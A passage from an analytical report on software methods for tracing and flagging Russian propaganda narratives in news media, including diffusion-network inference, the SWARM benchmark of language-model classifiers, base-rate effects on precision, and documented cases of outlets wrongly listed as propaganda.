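But stance towards a name is a crude measure of stance towards a narrative. In the last week of the study, the anti-Ukrainian story that grew fastest on unreliable sites was an interview in which Douglas Macgregor, a retired American colonel, called President Zelensky a "puppet". Macgregor did say this, so an accurate report of the interview would contain the same hostile words whether or not the newspaper agreed with him.

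Some of the system's results look like mistakes of this kind. When the researchers traced anti-vaccine articles, Science-Based Medicine appeared to take more from other sites than any other reliable site did, but it quotes anti-vaccine claims to rebut them. The system also listed *The Moscow Times*, an independent newspaper whose staff left Russia after the invasion, among the influential sources of anti-Ukrainian content.

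### How NETINF infers who copied whom

The last step uses an algorithm called NETINF, which *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (2010) introduced. Its only evidence is the time at which each site published each story. It assumes that a site took the story from exactly one other site, and that a short gap between two posts makes copying more likely than a long one. It then looks for the network of links, G, that best explains all the publication times:

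P(stories | G) = ∏ over stories [ max over routes T of ∏ P(i → j) ]

Here T is a possible route for one story through the links in G, and P(i → j) is the probability that site j took the story from site i. This probability falls exponentially as the gap grows.

Suppose that three sites publish four stories on these days:

| Story | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
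| 2 | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 3 |
| 3 | Day 0 | Did not publish | Day 4 |
| 4 | Did not publish | Day 0 | Day 1 |

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each extra day subtracts a fixed amount from the score. In this simplified version, for each story it explains, a link scores 5 points minus one point for every day between the two posts. A link from B to C would score 4 points for story 1, 3 for story 2 and 4 for story 4, a total of 11. A link from A to B would score 8, and one from A to C would score 6.

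The program first adds the link from B to C, which raises the score the most. This link explains C's versions of stories 1 and 2 better than a link from A would, so a link from A to C would now add only one point, for story 3. The program adds the link from A to B next, which brings the score to 19 of a possible 20. Hanley and colleagues stopped adding links at 90 per cent of the total gain. Under that rule, the program would stop here, with a network in which A's stories reach C through B.

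Suppose instead that all three sites got the story from a news agency outside the data, and that A has the fastest editors and C the slowest. The publication times could be the same as if the sites had copied from one another, and the program would then draw the same two links.

### Copies from unreliable sites

NETINF inferred 37,670 links from the full set of stories. Hanley and colleagues used these links to estimate where each group of sites got its copied stories. They repeated the analysis for 6,762 stories on which unreliable sites had published more articles than either other group.

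| Sites that copied | Share from unreliable sites, all stories | Share from unreliable sites, stories they dominated |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 10% | 44% |
| Mixed | 13% | 53% |
| Unreliable | 27% | 75% |

The figure of 44 per cent may overstate how much respectable newspapers take from disreputable ones, because the researchers selected the stories that unreliable sites had published the most about. A program that picked an earlier article on such a story at random would often land on an unreliable site. Without a comparison against random picks, nobody can tell how much of the 44 per cent reflects influence.

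Across the full set, reliable sites published 62 per cent of the articles, mixed sites 30 per cent and unreliable sites 9 per cent. These shares allow a rough comparison with the sources NETINF inferred. For reliable sites, those sources were 60 per cent reliable, 30 per cent mixed and 10 per cent unreliable, almost exactly what a random draw from all the articles would give. Unreliable sites, by contrast, took 27 per cent of their copied stories from one another, three times their share of the articles.

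We also can't learn much about obscure websites from the 44 per cent figure. The *Daily Mail* was the most common source of these stories for reliable sites, at 14 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the conspiracy forum Above Top Secret. A story that a newspaper picks up from one of Britain's largest tabloids hasn't necessarily passed through an obscure site.

The researchers also ran NETINF on articles that were hostile to particular subjects. For anti-Ukrainian articles, the three sites that supplied the most to other sites were RT, Sputnik and News Front, all well-known Russian propaganda outlets. This agrees with other evidence investigators have, which is some reason to trust the method's overall results, though it doesn't validate individual links between sites.

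### Timing as evidence of copying

Copies appeared an average of 38.4 days after their inferred sources. Reliable sites took about 37 days to pick up a story from another reliable site and about 46 days from an unreliable one. The Cartier story spread in less than a week.

An average delay of more than five weeks suggests that many of the inferred copies were articles on subjects that stayed in the news for months, though a few very long gaps may have raised the average. For example, two outlets could have covered different Tesla crashes several weeks apart and had their articles placed in one cluster. The nine-day difference between 37 and 46 may show that reliable newspapers hesitate over stories from unreliable sites, as Hanley and colleagues suggest for the stories those sites dominate. It may also mean that the two groups cover different kinds of subjects.

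Yahoo News, which mainly republishes other outlets' work, was the most influential site in the full network. NETINF may have credited Yahoo with stories that other sites took directly from the Associated Press or Reuters.

Specialists have long known about these problems. *Estimating Diffusion Network Structures* (2014), a theoretical study of a closely related method, acknowledges that it assumes every post results from spread within the network and that researchers have recorded every post. Neither assumption is true of planted news, which often starts on a site or video channel that nobody monitors. *Bayesian inference of network structure from information cascades* (2019) describes a common remedy, which is to add an imaginary source that can reach every site with some small probability. Researchers must choose that probability, and changing it trades missed links against false ones.

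Another approach estimates outside influence from the data. A Hawkes process models how often a site publishes on a subject:

λⱼ(t) = bⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼ g(t − tᵢ)

The rate for site j at time t is λⱼ(t). The background rate, bⱼ, covers everything that earlier posts in the data don't explain, including the influence of sources outside the data. Each earlier post by a site i, at time tᵢ, raises the rate by an amount that depends on the weight wᵢⱼ and the time-varying function g.

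In *Partial Mobilization*, Hanley and Durumeric (2024) applied a Hawkes model to 16 Russian outlets and 732 Telegram channels, and their results show how misleading the order of publication can be. The model attributed 26.7 per cent of ukraina.ru's articles to activity on Telegram but only 2.3 per cent of ura.news's, even though topics that had appeared first on Telegram accounted for similar shares of the two outlets' text (28 and 26 per cent, respectively). A shared outside source can still appear as influence in the model, but the model doesn't have to attribute every article to a source within the data.

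Publication dates can also be false. Heppell, Bontcheva and Scarton (2023), in *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites*, studied Reliable Recent News, a site linked to Doppelgänger, and War on Fakes, which poses as a fact-checker. Both often gave translated articles the date of the original, in two cases 136 days before the translation went online. The researchers noticed because the sites' publishing software numbers articles in the order they are created, so a backdated article has a number too high for its date. A program that relied on the printed dates would have placed some translations months too early. The backdated articles were mostly not in English, so backdating would cause more errors in a multilingual system than in the one Hanley and colleagues built.

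### An American network and a reliability score

The system's clearest success was finding 338 sites that belonged to one American publisher. Hanley and colleagues ran NETINF on 40,325 stories that unreliable and mixed sites had dominated, then used a standard algorithm to find groups of sites with many links among themselves. The 338 sites formed one such group. They had names such as South Indy News and North Alaska News and looked like local newspapers, but they largely repeated the same text. Registration records showed that all of them used the same registrar, Epik, and the researchers established that their owner was Metric Media, a company that publishes algorithmically generated articles and promotes right-wing views.

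NETINF's links between Metric Media's sites were literally wrong, since sites with one owner don't need to copy from each other, but they gave the researchers a lead to confirm with provenance evidence. Membership of a group would not have been enough to show coordination, because the same analysis also produced a group of 885 mainstream and tabloid sites and another of 492 local ones, and nobody suggests those sites were coordinated. A search for identical text might have found Metric Media's sites more directly. The method also can't tell a foreign state from a domestic company, since both may run many sites that publish the same things.

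The researchers also tested whether a site's stances could predict its reliability rating. They trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the sites, using the share of each site's passages for and against various subjects, and tested it on about 400 others. It told unreliable sites from the rest with 85.9 per cent accuracy. Because a quarter of the sites were unreliable, labelling every site "not unreliable" would have been right about 75 per cent of the time. The classifier made a little over two-fifths fewer errors than that.

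Hostility to Pfizer and vaccines was among the stances most typical of unreliable sites, which also leaned right. A classifier trained this way may partly detect political opinions, which is a serious objection to using it to decide whom to investigate.

### SWARM: judging whether a text endorses a narrative

A more direct approach is to ask whether a text supports a particular narrative. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this in nine languages. It lists 20 narratives that recur in Russian state media and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as "Do sanctions against Russia primarily harm the economy and population of the EU?" A document counts as supporting the narrative if its answer is clearly yes.

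In January 2024 they sent 360 queries to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo from six countries. Half of the queries used the language of the propaganda ("Western sanctions are ruining Europe's economy") and half were neutral ("effects of Western sanctions on Europe's economy"). They sampled 300 results per language and kept the 2,183 that had usable text. Two people judged an English translation of each document, and a third settled disagreements.

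The coding counted 388 documents, or 18 per cent, as supporting a narrative. The coders' agreement was only 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They rarely disagreed about concrete assertions, such as the claim that the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology, but they disagreed about a quarter of the documents on whether Russia's economy was stable despite sanctions, since an article can report growth figures without drawing a conclusion. When a third person settled a disagreement, they usually decided that the document did not support the narrative. The team repeated the Polish coding because the first round had found support so often.

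Tonneau and colleagues then compared several ways of finding the 388 documents. All the results below are for English translations.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of Russian propaganda sites | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| XLM-R, trained on the labels | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| SetFit, trained on the labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
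| GPT-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 achieved the best overall result, an F1 of 0.73, when it read the documents in their original languages. The language models used a fixed prompt that contained one example and was not tuned on these documents, so a better prompt or a newer model might do better. But trained people often disagreed about the labels, so some of the remaining errors are probably disputes about what counts as support.

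The smaller models' main mistake was treating discussion of a narrative as endorsement. Qwen2.5-7B flagged roughly 590 documents, nearly half of which did not support the narrative. GPT-5-nano's false alarms were most common on subjects that a newspaper can easily cover without taking Russia's side, such as the country's law against "gay propaganda". It missed support more often when a document only implied it, as in articles about the strength of the Russian economy. GPT-5.4 raised about 100 false alarms, around a third as many as Qwen2.5-7B, but missed more of the supporting documents.

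The results varied by language:

| Language | Documents that support a narrative | Coder agreement | Blocklist recall | GPT-5.4's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 36% | 0.62 | 69% | 0.82 |
| German | 21% | 0.47 | 4% | 0.68 |
| English | 20% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.74 |
| Arabic | 18% | 0.53 | 43% | 0.65 |
| Portuguese | 17% | 0.59 | 15% | 0.60 |
| Ukrainian | 15% | 0.60 | 49% | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 14% | 0.47 | 38% | 0.65 |
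| Polish | 10% | 0.44 | 17% | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 8% | 0.56 | 6% | 0.73 |

F1 tends to be higher where more of the documents support a narrative, which partly explains the good score in Russian. Tonneau and colleagues don't publish GPT-5.4's precision and recall for each language, but their other figures imply that both were about 0.8 in Russian and 0.6 in Portuguese. In Polish, they imply recall of about 0.75 and precision of about 0.6, so roughly two in five flagged documents would have been false alarms. The Hindi figures mean little because only 17 Hindi documents supported a narrative.

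The blocklist missed 251 of the 388 supporting documents. Of the missed documents, 173 were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and had become a "boomerang" for Europe. The blocklist caught only 4 per cent of the German-language supporting documents.

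Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a document's source is no substitute for its content. Supporting a narrative also does not show where a text came from. The commentator in *taz* may have reached that view by reading economic statistics. Many people who have never read RT would answer yes to some of the 20 questions, such as whether European foreign policy has double standards. SWARM can therefore test whether software recognises agreement with Moscow, but counting supporting articles in the German press would not measure Russian influence on it.

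### Sorting articles into known narratives

SWARM's models had to assess one narrative at a time. A monitoring service may instead want software that identifies which of many narratives an article contains. Piskorski and colleagues organised a competition on this task, using about 2,400 articles on the war in Ukraine or climate change, written in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian. Annotators labelled each article with one or more broad narratives, such as "Discrediting Ukraine", and with more specific narratives within them. Articles had an average of 2.4 specific labels.

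The organisers calculated an F1 for each article by comparing its predicted labels with the right ones, then took the average. The best scores were:

| Language | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.535 |
| Russian | 0.518 |
| Portuguese | 0.480 |
| Bulgarian | 0.460 |
| English | 0.438 |

Random guessing scored 0.02 or less, so the systems had learned something, but even the best made many mistakes. Success in one language also didn't guarantee success in another. The team that won in Hindi scored 0.03 in both Russian and Portuguese.

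The annotators often disagreed too. Their alpha for the specific narratives was 0.46 overall, well below the usually recommended 0.667, and only Bulgarian came close, with 0.64. A text about the cost of sanctions might reasonably count as criticism of the West, praise for Russia's resilience or both. Curators later reviewed the labels, which made them more consistent but couldn't remove the ambiguity.

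Labelling smaller units of text might help. *PolyNarrative* (Nikolaidis, 2025) describes a related collection in four languages in which annotators labelled individual paragraphs. A system trained on such data could show a reviewer which paragraph led to its decision, and the reviewer could then check whether that paragraph endorsed the narrative or only quoted it.

Like a claim matcher, a classifier of this kind can find only the narratives already on its list. Piskorski and colleagues say that experienced media analysts drew up their list and that it reflects the interests of Western institutions. Most of its entries on the war describe pro-Russian positions, though it does include "Overpraising the West". The list would be a poor tool for comparing Russian propaganda with, for example, the American military's covert campaigns in Central Asia.

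### Following stories from one language to another

Storm-1516's stories often change language before reaching their audience, but Hanley and colleagues' system processes only English. The researchers explain that their keyword extraction method does not work directly across languages, and that no multilingual model was accurate enough at detecting stance on arbitrary subjects.

The grouping step is easier to extend. In their study of Russian outlets and Telegram, Hanley and Durumeric tested how well a multilingual embedding model identified pairs of texts on the same topic. At a similarity of about 0.7, 85 per cent of English pairs were on the same topic, compared with only 49 per cent of Russian pairs and 62 per cent of pairs in a test that combined the two languages. They had to raise the threshold to 0.8 to reach about 90 per cent in the combined test. The person who checked the pairs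 couldn't read Russian and relied on Google Translate, so these figures are approximate.

*Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2025) presents a later system that works in 54 languages. Its model is trained to represent each article as an embedding of 768 numbers. The first 192 describe the article's broad theme, the first 384 its topic, and all 768 the particular event. The system sorts articles into themes, then divides each theme into topics and each topic into stories. On a benchmark of news in ten languages, its F1 was 0.85 for themes, 0.82 for topics and 0.80 for stories. BERTopic, a widely used alternative, scored 0.61 for stories with the same embeddings.

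The results for the extra languages are less certain, because the researchers used GPT-4o to translate both the training articles and the additional test articles. Real Burmese news may differ from English news machine-translated into Burmese. Even on the translations, the Burmese embeddings matched the English ones much less closely than the Portuguese embeddings did.

The system's themes also group articles by subject rather than by narrative. When the researchers applied the system to BBC articles from 2023, one of the largest themes had the keywords "Ukraine", "Russia" and "Gaza". It contained 1,838 articles about two wars, regardless of whom the articles blamed. An investigator would still need a tool like the ones SWARM tests to find the articles that endorse a particular narrative.

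Larger archives could help investigators find where a story originated. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, the public web archive. The collection keeps duplicates so that a researcher can look up a sentence and see which outlets published it and when. According to the paper, the same search reveals both coordinated operations and ordinary syndication. The search finds only exact wording, so it would miss translated versions of a story. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes an open collection of 118 million state media articles in many languages. Investigators could search for copies of these articles, as Schafer and colleagues did with RT's.

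None of these studies tests whether software can reconstruct the route of a story that investigators have already traced by hand. The Cartier story would make a good test because it appeared in French before English. A system that read only English news sites would at best have identified the Nigerian newspaper *The Nation* as the origin, as the Russian outlets did.

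## What error rates mean when millions of articles are scanned

GPT-5.4 was right about 73 per cent of the documents it flagged in the SWARM test, where 18 per cent of all documents supported a Russian narrative. Planted stories probably make up a much smaller share of what thousands of news sites publish. A system that scanned those sites with the same recall and false-positive rate could therefore be wrong about most of the articles it flagged.

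### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of everything the system scans, a share rb is laundered and flagged, and a share f(1 − b) is innocent and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose that 1,000 of a million articles are laundered, and that a program has a recall of 97 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3 per cent. It flags 970 of the laundered articles. It also flags 3 per cent of the other 999,000, which is 29,970. Its precision is 970 / 30,940, or about 3 per cent. On a test set divided equally between laundered and innocent articles, the same program would have a precision of 97 per cent.

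These rates are roughly in line with the best score in Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's claim-matching test, though their system's errors were mostly missed matches, so its false-positive rate was probably below 3 per cent. Because the base rate is low, that difference matters a great deal. A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would leave only 999 wrong flags and raise precision to about 49 per cent, whereas perfect recall would add just 30 correct flags.

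| Laundered articles per million (assumed) | Precision if f = 3% | Precision if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 91% |

The figures that Tonneau and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.5 per cent of the documents that did not support a narrative. If one in 1,000 articles supported a narrative, that rate and the model's recall of 69 per cent would give a precision of about 1 per cent. It would probably do better in practice, because every SWARM document came from a search on a propaganda topic. A system that scanned whole newspapers would also process football reports and recipes, which should cause few false alarms.

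### Why nobody knows the base rate

The figure of 1,000 in a million is an assumption. The true share is unknown because counts include only the stories that someone has exposed, and it varies with the sites scanned. Nearly everything on a Pravda site is copied propaganda, while a week of local newspapers may contain no planted stories. People also disagree about whether to count some articles, such as an RT story that a site reprints with a credit at the bottom of the page.

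If one article in 1,000 were laundered, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about five, and researchers would have to trace the origins of all 5,000 to find them.

It is tempting to work backwards from the flags instead. If s is the share of articles that the program flags, then

b = (s − f) / (r − f)

In the example, s is 3.094 per cent, and the formula correctly gives a base rate of 0.1 per cent. But if the developers had measured the false-positive rate as 2.9 per cent instead of 3, they would estimate about 2,060 laundered articles in the million. If they had measured it as 3.1 per cent, their estimate would be negative. Tonneau and colleagues recommend correcting for a model's errors when estimating how much propaganda search engines return. That is good advice at a base rate of 18 per cent, but at 0.1 per cent the correction requires a more accurate false-positive rate than most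 tests can provide.

### Adding up flags to judge an outlet

Investigators usually want to know about outlets more than single articles, and it seems reasonable to distrust a site once several of its articles have been flagged. If the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent outlet with n articles receives at least three wrong flags is

1 − Σ C(n, k) fᵏ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1 and 2

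where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k articles from n. At a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, the results are:

| Articles scanned | Innocent outlets with three or more flags |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 50 | 19% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 200 | 94% |

The rule mostly measures how much an outlet publishes. An honest site that published as much as DC Weekly, which averaged 94 articles a day, would reach 200 articles in just over two days.

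The Alliance for Securing Democracy's rule for its dashboard of RT copies counted a site's matches without considering how many articles the site published. Long passages of identical text rarely occur by chance, so there was a greater risk that large aggregators would qualify than that random errors would accumulate.

A rule based on the share of articles flagged removes the bias against busy sites. If the rule caught only outlets with more than 10 per cent of their articles flagged, it would catch fewer than one in a million innocent outlets with 200 articles, again assuming independent errors. But it would also miss a real newspaper that sold space to the operators a few times a year, as *The Nation* did for the Cartier story.

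### Errors that cluster

Real errors are not independent. Suppose that a program wrongly flags 30 per cent of innocent articles about sanctions and no others, and that sanctions are the subject of 10 per cent of innocent articles. Its overall false-positive rate is still 3 per cent. An outlet that never covers sanctions will have no false positives, but a trade journal that devotes half its articles to them will have a false-positive rate of 15 per cent. With only 20 articles, the journal has a 60 per cent chance of receiving at least three flags. With 200, it has about a 97 per cent chance of exceeding the 10 per cent limit and being wrongly classed as suspect under the rule that looked almost infallible.

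SWARM contains errors of this type. GPT-5-nano's wrong flags were concentrated on a few questions, such as whether the gender debate is an agenda of European elites and whether Western media censor important information. Conservative sites and left-wing critics of the press often write about these subjects, so they would probably get more wrong flags than a paper that covers town councils. Scanning more of their articles would raise the program's confidence in the wrong result.

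Errors can also cluster by language, since GPT-5.4's precision was much lower in Portuguese than in Russian. Syndication spreads errors further, because a program that misjudges one Associated Press article will probably misjudge the same text at every newspaper that prints it. Those unrelated papers may then look like a network.

### What a test score leaves out

Most test sets are too small to establish the very low false-positive rate that large-scale scanning requires. If a program makes no false alarms on n innocent items, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's test had 500 non-matching pairs, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a rate of 0.6 per cent. At that rate, the example of a million articles would produce about 6,000 false alarms, and precision would be 14 per cent. A test would need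 roughly 3,000 innocent items with no false alarms to show that the rate was below 0.1 per cent.

The human labels would also have to be that accurate. In SWARM, the first two coders disagreed on 16 per cent of the documents they both judged. The collection also includes 16 groups of nearly identical documents, and the final labels contradict each other in two of them. A measured error rate of a fraction of a per cent would mean little with labels this inconsistent.

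Test sets go out of date too. Tonneau and colleagues collected their search results on 29 and 30 January 2024, before most of Storm-1516's known stories existed. A newer model may have read the test documents in training or may know how the events in them turned out, and neither advantage would help it with a newly invented story.

Some tests use a list of suspect sites as the answer key, so a program scores well by repeating the list's mistakes. Such lists often draw on one another. In 2019 the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, published an index of unreliable news sites, which Golding (2019) presented in *UnNews* as a resource for researchers. Hearing Voices' *Unreliable News Sites*, apparently a draft of the index, cites older lists by PolitiFact, Snopes and others among its sources and leaves the project's own criteria for a later release. Poynter withdrew the index on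 2 May 2019 because of "weaknesses in the methodology". A researcher who continued to test programs against a downloaded copy would have carried those weaknesses into the results.

Operators adapt to detectors, and publishing a detector's test data may help them do so. Tonneau and colleagues release SWARM only to researchers who apply for it, partly because someone could use the labels to write propaganda that avoids detection. This precaution is sensible, but it makes it harder for an outlet flagged by a tool to check the data used to test that tool.

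### What a field evaluation would need

A credible evaluation would test the program on the articles it is meant to scan. The developers would first freeze its settings. Investigators who had not seen its results would then trace the origins of a random sample of flagged and unflagged articles, using ownership records, earlier copies and interviews as well as the text. They would publish error rates by language, subject and political leaning, count the outlets wrongly flagged, and record how long the checking took. They would repeat the test a year later, after operators had time to adapt.

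Recall would be the hardest figure to obtain. In the example, the program misses 30 laundered articles among about 969,000 that it doesn't flag, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged articles would most likely contain none of them. An easier method is to check whether the program finds operations that other people expose after its settings are fixed, but this over-represents operators careless enough to be caught.

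None of the studies of copied text, claims and narratives measured both precision and recall on a random sample of the articles that a monitor would scan. A platform or government may have done so and kept the results private.

### Outlets and people on the wrong list

Much of the public evidence about errors in practice therefore comes from people who objected to being on a list. The best-known dispute began in November 2016, when an anonymous group called PropOrNot named about 200 websites as Russian propaganda outlets. The list included RT and Sputnik, but also the Drudge Report, Truthout, Black Agenda Report and Antiwar.com (The Intercept, 2016).

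For *An Initial Set of Sites That Reliably Echo Russian Propaganda* (2016), PropOrNot flagged sites by their content, timing, technical features and mentions in other reports, then checked each one against the criteria it had not used the first time. A site qualified if it consistently and uncritically repeated Russian state media or sent readers to them. The group considered it "in an important sense irrelevant" whether the people who ran the site were paid, sincere or after advertising money.

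Under this definition, flagging an American who opposed intervention in Syria for his own reasons could count as a correct result. Adrian Chen of *The New Yorker* objected, according to a summary by CCLP, a research centre at the University of Southern California, that the criteria could cover any outlet that had published anything even vaguely pro-Russian. The group offered to delist any site whose operators understood that Putin's Russia was a "brutal authoritarian kleptocracy" and resolved to help do something about it. Agreeing to this would not change a site's origins, so the group was at least partly judging opinions.

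*The Washington Post* gave the list a huge audience with a story on 24 November. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Washington Post fake news story blurs the definition of fake news* (2016), the newspaper reported the findings without caveats, and some of the sites said it had never contacted them. Two weeks later, the *Post* added a note saying it did not vouch for the findings about any individual outlet. By then the label had done some harm. Jeffrey St. Clair of CounterPunch said he had found 1,000 emails the morning after the story, mostly hate mail and death threats (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *We Demand That PropOrNot Remove Its Blacklist Report and Browser Tool*, 2016).

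PropOrNot removed CounterPunch and four other sites from its list, including one about nutrition, after what it called constructive conversations. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the group denied that its work was McCarthyism, saying it accused nobody of breaking the law and wanted nobody punished for speaking. In the same answer, it said it strongly suspected that some of the people involved had violated the Espionage Act and other laws, and it called for government investigations. The group stayed anonymous, saying it feared intimidation, and did not publish all its methods, so outsiders could not fully check why it had listed a particular site.

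Some of the list's entries look more justified now. *Veterans Today* was on it, and in 2025 the site republished the Foundation to Battle Injustice's invented story about Moldova's president. But that one case doesn't validate the other entries, which relied on the same broad test.

People have made similar mistakes without software. By early 2018, EUvsDisinfo, a website run by the European Union's diplomatic service, had listed five items from Dutch media in its database of pro-Kremlin disinformation. *KwartaalSignaal 147*, from the Dutch legal review *KwartaalSignaal*, reports that four of the five were factually correct and that the same Belgian-Ukrainian organisation had reported all of them. These were the entries that the Dutch press had examined, so four out of five is not an error rate for the whole database.

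The method explains much of what went wrong. *Europe want to crack down on fake news* (2018), a reposted press article, says that only three people worked full time on the database, and that the Ukrainian activists who had sent in three of the Dutch articles spoke no Dutch. The database listed an article from GeenStijl, a provocative blog, as repeating old disinformation with "no supporting facts", but according to a legal complaint described by Poynter (2018), the article linked to its sources and was written in the blog's usual ironic tone. The task force behind the database removed three of the articles after their publishers took legal action. It said it had "wrongly included" the one from *De Gelderlander*, a regional newspaper, in a statement of 8 March 2018 reproduced in Lead Stories' *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure*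 (2018). Data from EUvsDisinfo later formed part of the blocklist that Tonneau and colleagues tested.

### The dispute over Hamilton 68

Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that the Alliance for Securing Democracy ran from August 2017 to December 2018. It showed which hashtags, topics and links were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts, whose names the organisation kept secret.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explains how its team chose the accounts. The team began with three networks: openly pro-Russian users, accounts that had spread disinformation in step with RT and Sputnik, and bots that amplified such accounts. Software then scored thousands of accounts by how much they interacted with others in the network. According to the document, the list included people who might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network. The team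 estimated that the list was "at least 98 percent accurate", with as many as 12 accounts that might not belong.

Twitter identified the accounts on the list from the dashboard's data requests. In early 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi published the company's internal messages. Racket News' *Move Over, Jayson Blair* reports that only 36 of the 644 accounts Twitter examined had been registered in Russia. It quotes a message in which Twitter's staff concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Taibbi wrote that most belonged to ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons, and called the project a scam.

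The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied in its *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard* that it had never described all the accounts as Russian or as bots. It blamed journalists, pundits and politicians for leaving out the context, and said it had repeatedly corrected them. It added that some of the supposedly ordinary people had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often shared.

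The figures of 98 per cent and 36 in 644 measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The organisation estimated how many accounts belonged to a loosely defined network, which an American could join by enthusiastically sharing certain material. Twitter counted accounts by where they were registered, which is also a poor test of Russian control, since an operator in Saint Petersburg can register an account elsewhere. The published methodology supports the organisation's claim that it disclosed its broad definition. But a reader who saw a dashboard of "Russian influence operations" could easily take 98 per cent to mean that nearly all the accounts worked for Russia.

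It is also unclear how the organisation arrived at that figure. According to the original methodology, the team "manually reviewed the final list", but according to the later fact sheet, it "did not individually review or verify all accounts". A partial review would fit both statements but would be a weak basis for such a precise claim. The organisation kept the names secret to protect the users from harassment and to stop them from changing their behaviour, so nobody on the list could object and outsiders could not test the estimate. Partly because of the organisation's discussions with Twitter, its next dashboard, Hamilton 2.0, followed only accounts openly tied to a government.

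### Combining independent evidence

A second test can remove most of the wrong flags if its errors have different causes from those of the first. Suppose, using invented rates, that a search for technical links to a known operation follows the program from the first example. The search finds links for 60 per cent of laundered articles and, for reasons such as shared hosting, for 0.5 per cent of innocent ones. A reviewer then checks the articles with links, confirming 90 per cent of the laundered ones and wrongly confirming 2 per cent of the innocent ones.

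| Articles that remain after | Laundered | Innocent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first program | 970 | 29,970 | 3% |
| The search for technical links | 582 | 150 | 80% |
| The reviewer | 524 | 3 | 99% |

At half an hour per article, one person would need about nine years to review everything the first program flagged, but only about nine weeks to review what was left after the second test. However, the second test also raises the number of laundered articles missed from 30 to 476 out of 1,000. The two-step system would also miss some types of laundering far more often than others. A genuine newspaper that prints a planted story usually has no technical link to the operators, so the second test would discard many of the cases in which a story had reached a trusted source.

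The gain in precision is much smaller if the two tests make the same mistakes. If the second test were another language model given the same text, it might also flag 30 per cent of the innocent articles that the first had flagged. About 9,000 innocent articles would remain alongside the 582 laundered ones, for a precision of 6 per cent.

Evidence from outside the text can also mislead. In 2024, Bavaria's domestic intelligence service (BayLfV) examined two Doppelgänger servers and listed the genuine websites whose articles the operators had promoted. The list, published in *Interne Details zu russischer Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“*, includes the *Berliner Zeitung*, the magazine *Focus* and Germany's federal statistics office. The service states explicitly that it does not accuse the people responsible for these sites of spreading propaganda or knowing about the campaign. A program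 that counted promotion by a Russian network as a sign of laundering would have flagged a press release from the statistics office.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude from their coders' disagreements that people tend to make the same mistake as the models, reading endorsement into a text that only discusses a subject. A reviewer who sees only the flagged article and the program's verdict is therefore likely to approve some wrong verdicts. Reviewers can catch more errors if they speak the article's language and have the outlet's ownership records, the earliest known copy of the story and a reply from the editor, but gathering this takes much longer than half an hour.

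## Who monitors narratives, and under what rules

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on who raises it. A researcher can publish a correction, but a government may already have asked a platform to remove the article, and a ratings company may have caused the publisher to lose advertising. These monitors work under very different rules. France has a dedicated agency, Viginum, and Britain has a team inside a ministry. The European Union relies on its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). The United States closed its main office for this work, the State Department's Global Engagement Center. Companies such as NewsGuard rate news sites for paying customers.

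| Monitor | What it examines | Legal basis | Who reviews it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viginum | Public posts on 16 named platforms | Two decrees of 2021 | An advisory ethics committee | Public exposure, warnings to election authorities |
| British team | Public posts about chosen narratives | A general ground in data protection law | Ministers; Parliament's intelligence committee sought a role | Flags to platforms |
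| Global Engagement Center (closed) | Foreign propaganda | Act of Congress | Congress and the courts | Grants, tips, promotion of detection tools |
| EEAS | Foreign manipulation of information | Mandate from EU governments | EU governments and Parliament | Public exposure, evidence for sanctions |
| Rating companies | News sites | None needed | Customers, and courts if someone sues | Loss of advertising |

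These monitors all face the practical problem that an analyst usually has to read a post before finding out whether a foreign state was behind it. Even a monitor that looks only for foreign operations will therefore examine some domestic speech.

### France: a definition that requires a foreign actor

France created Viginum by a decree of 13 July 2021. A second decree, of 7 December, allowed it to process personal data automatically. The government issued that decree only after the national data protection regulator, the CNIL, had given its opinion (Confrontations Europe, 2024). Viginum may pursue only operations that meet the four criteria in its founding decree. Deputies at an Assemblée nationale hearing in the 2025–26 session heard that the first criterion was foreign involvement.

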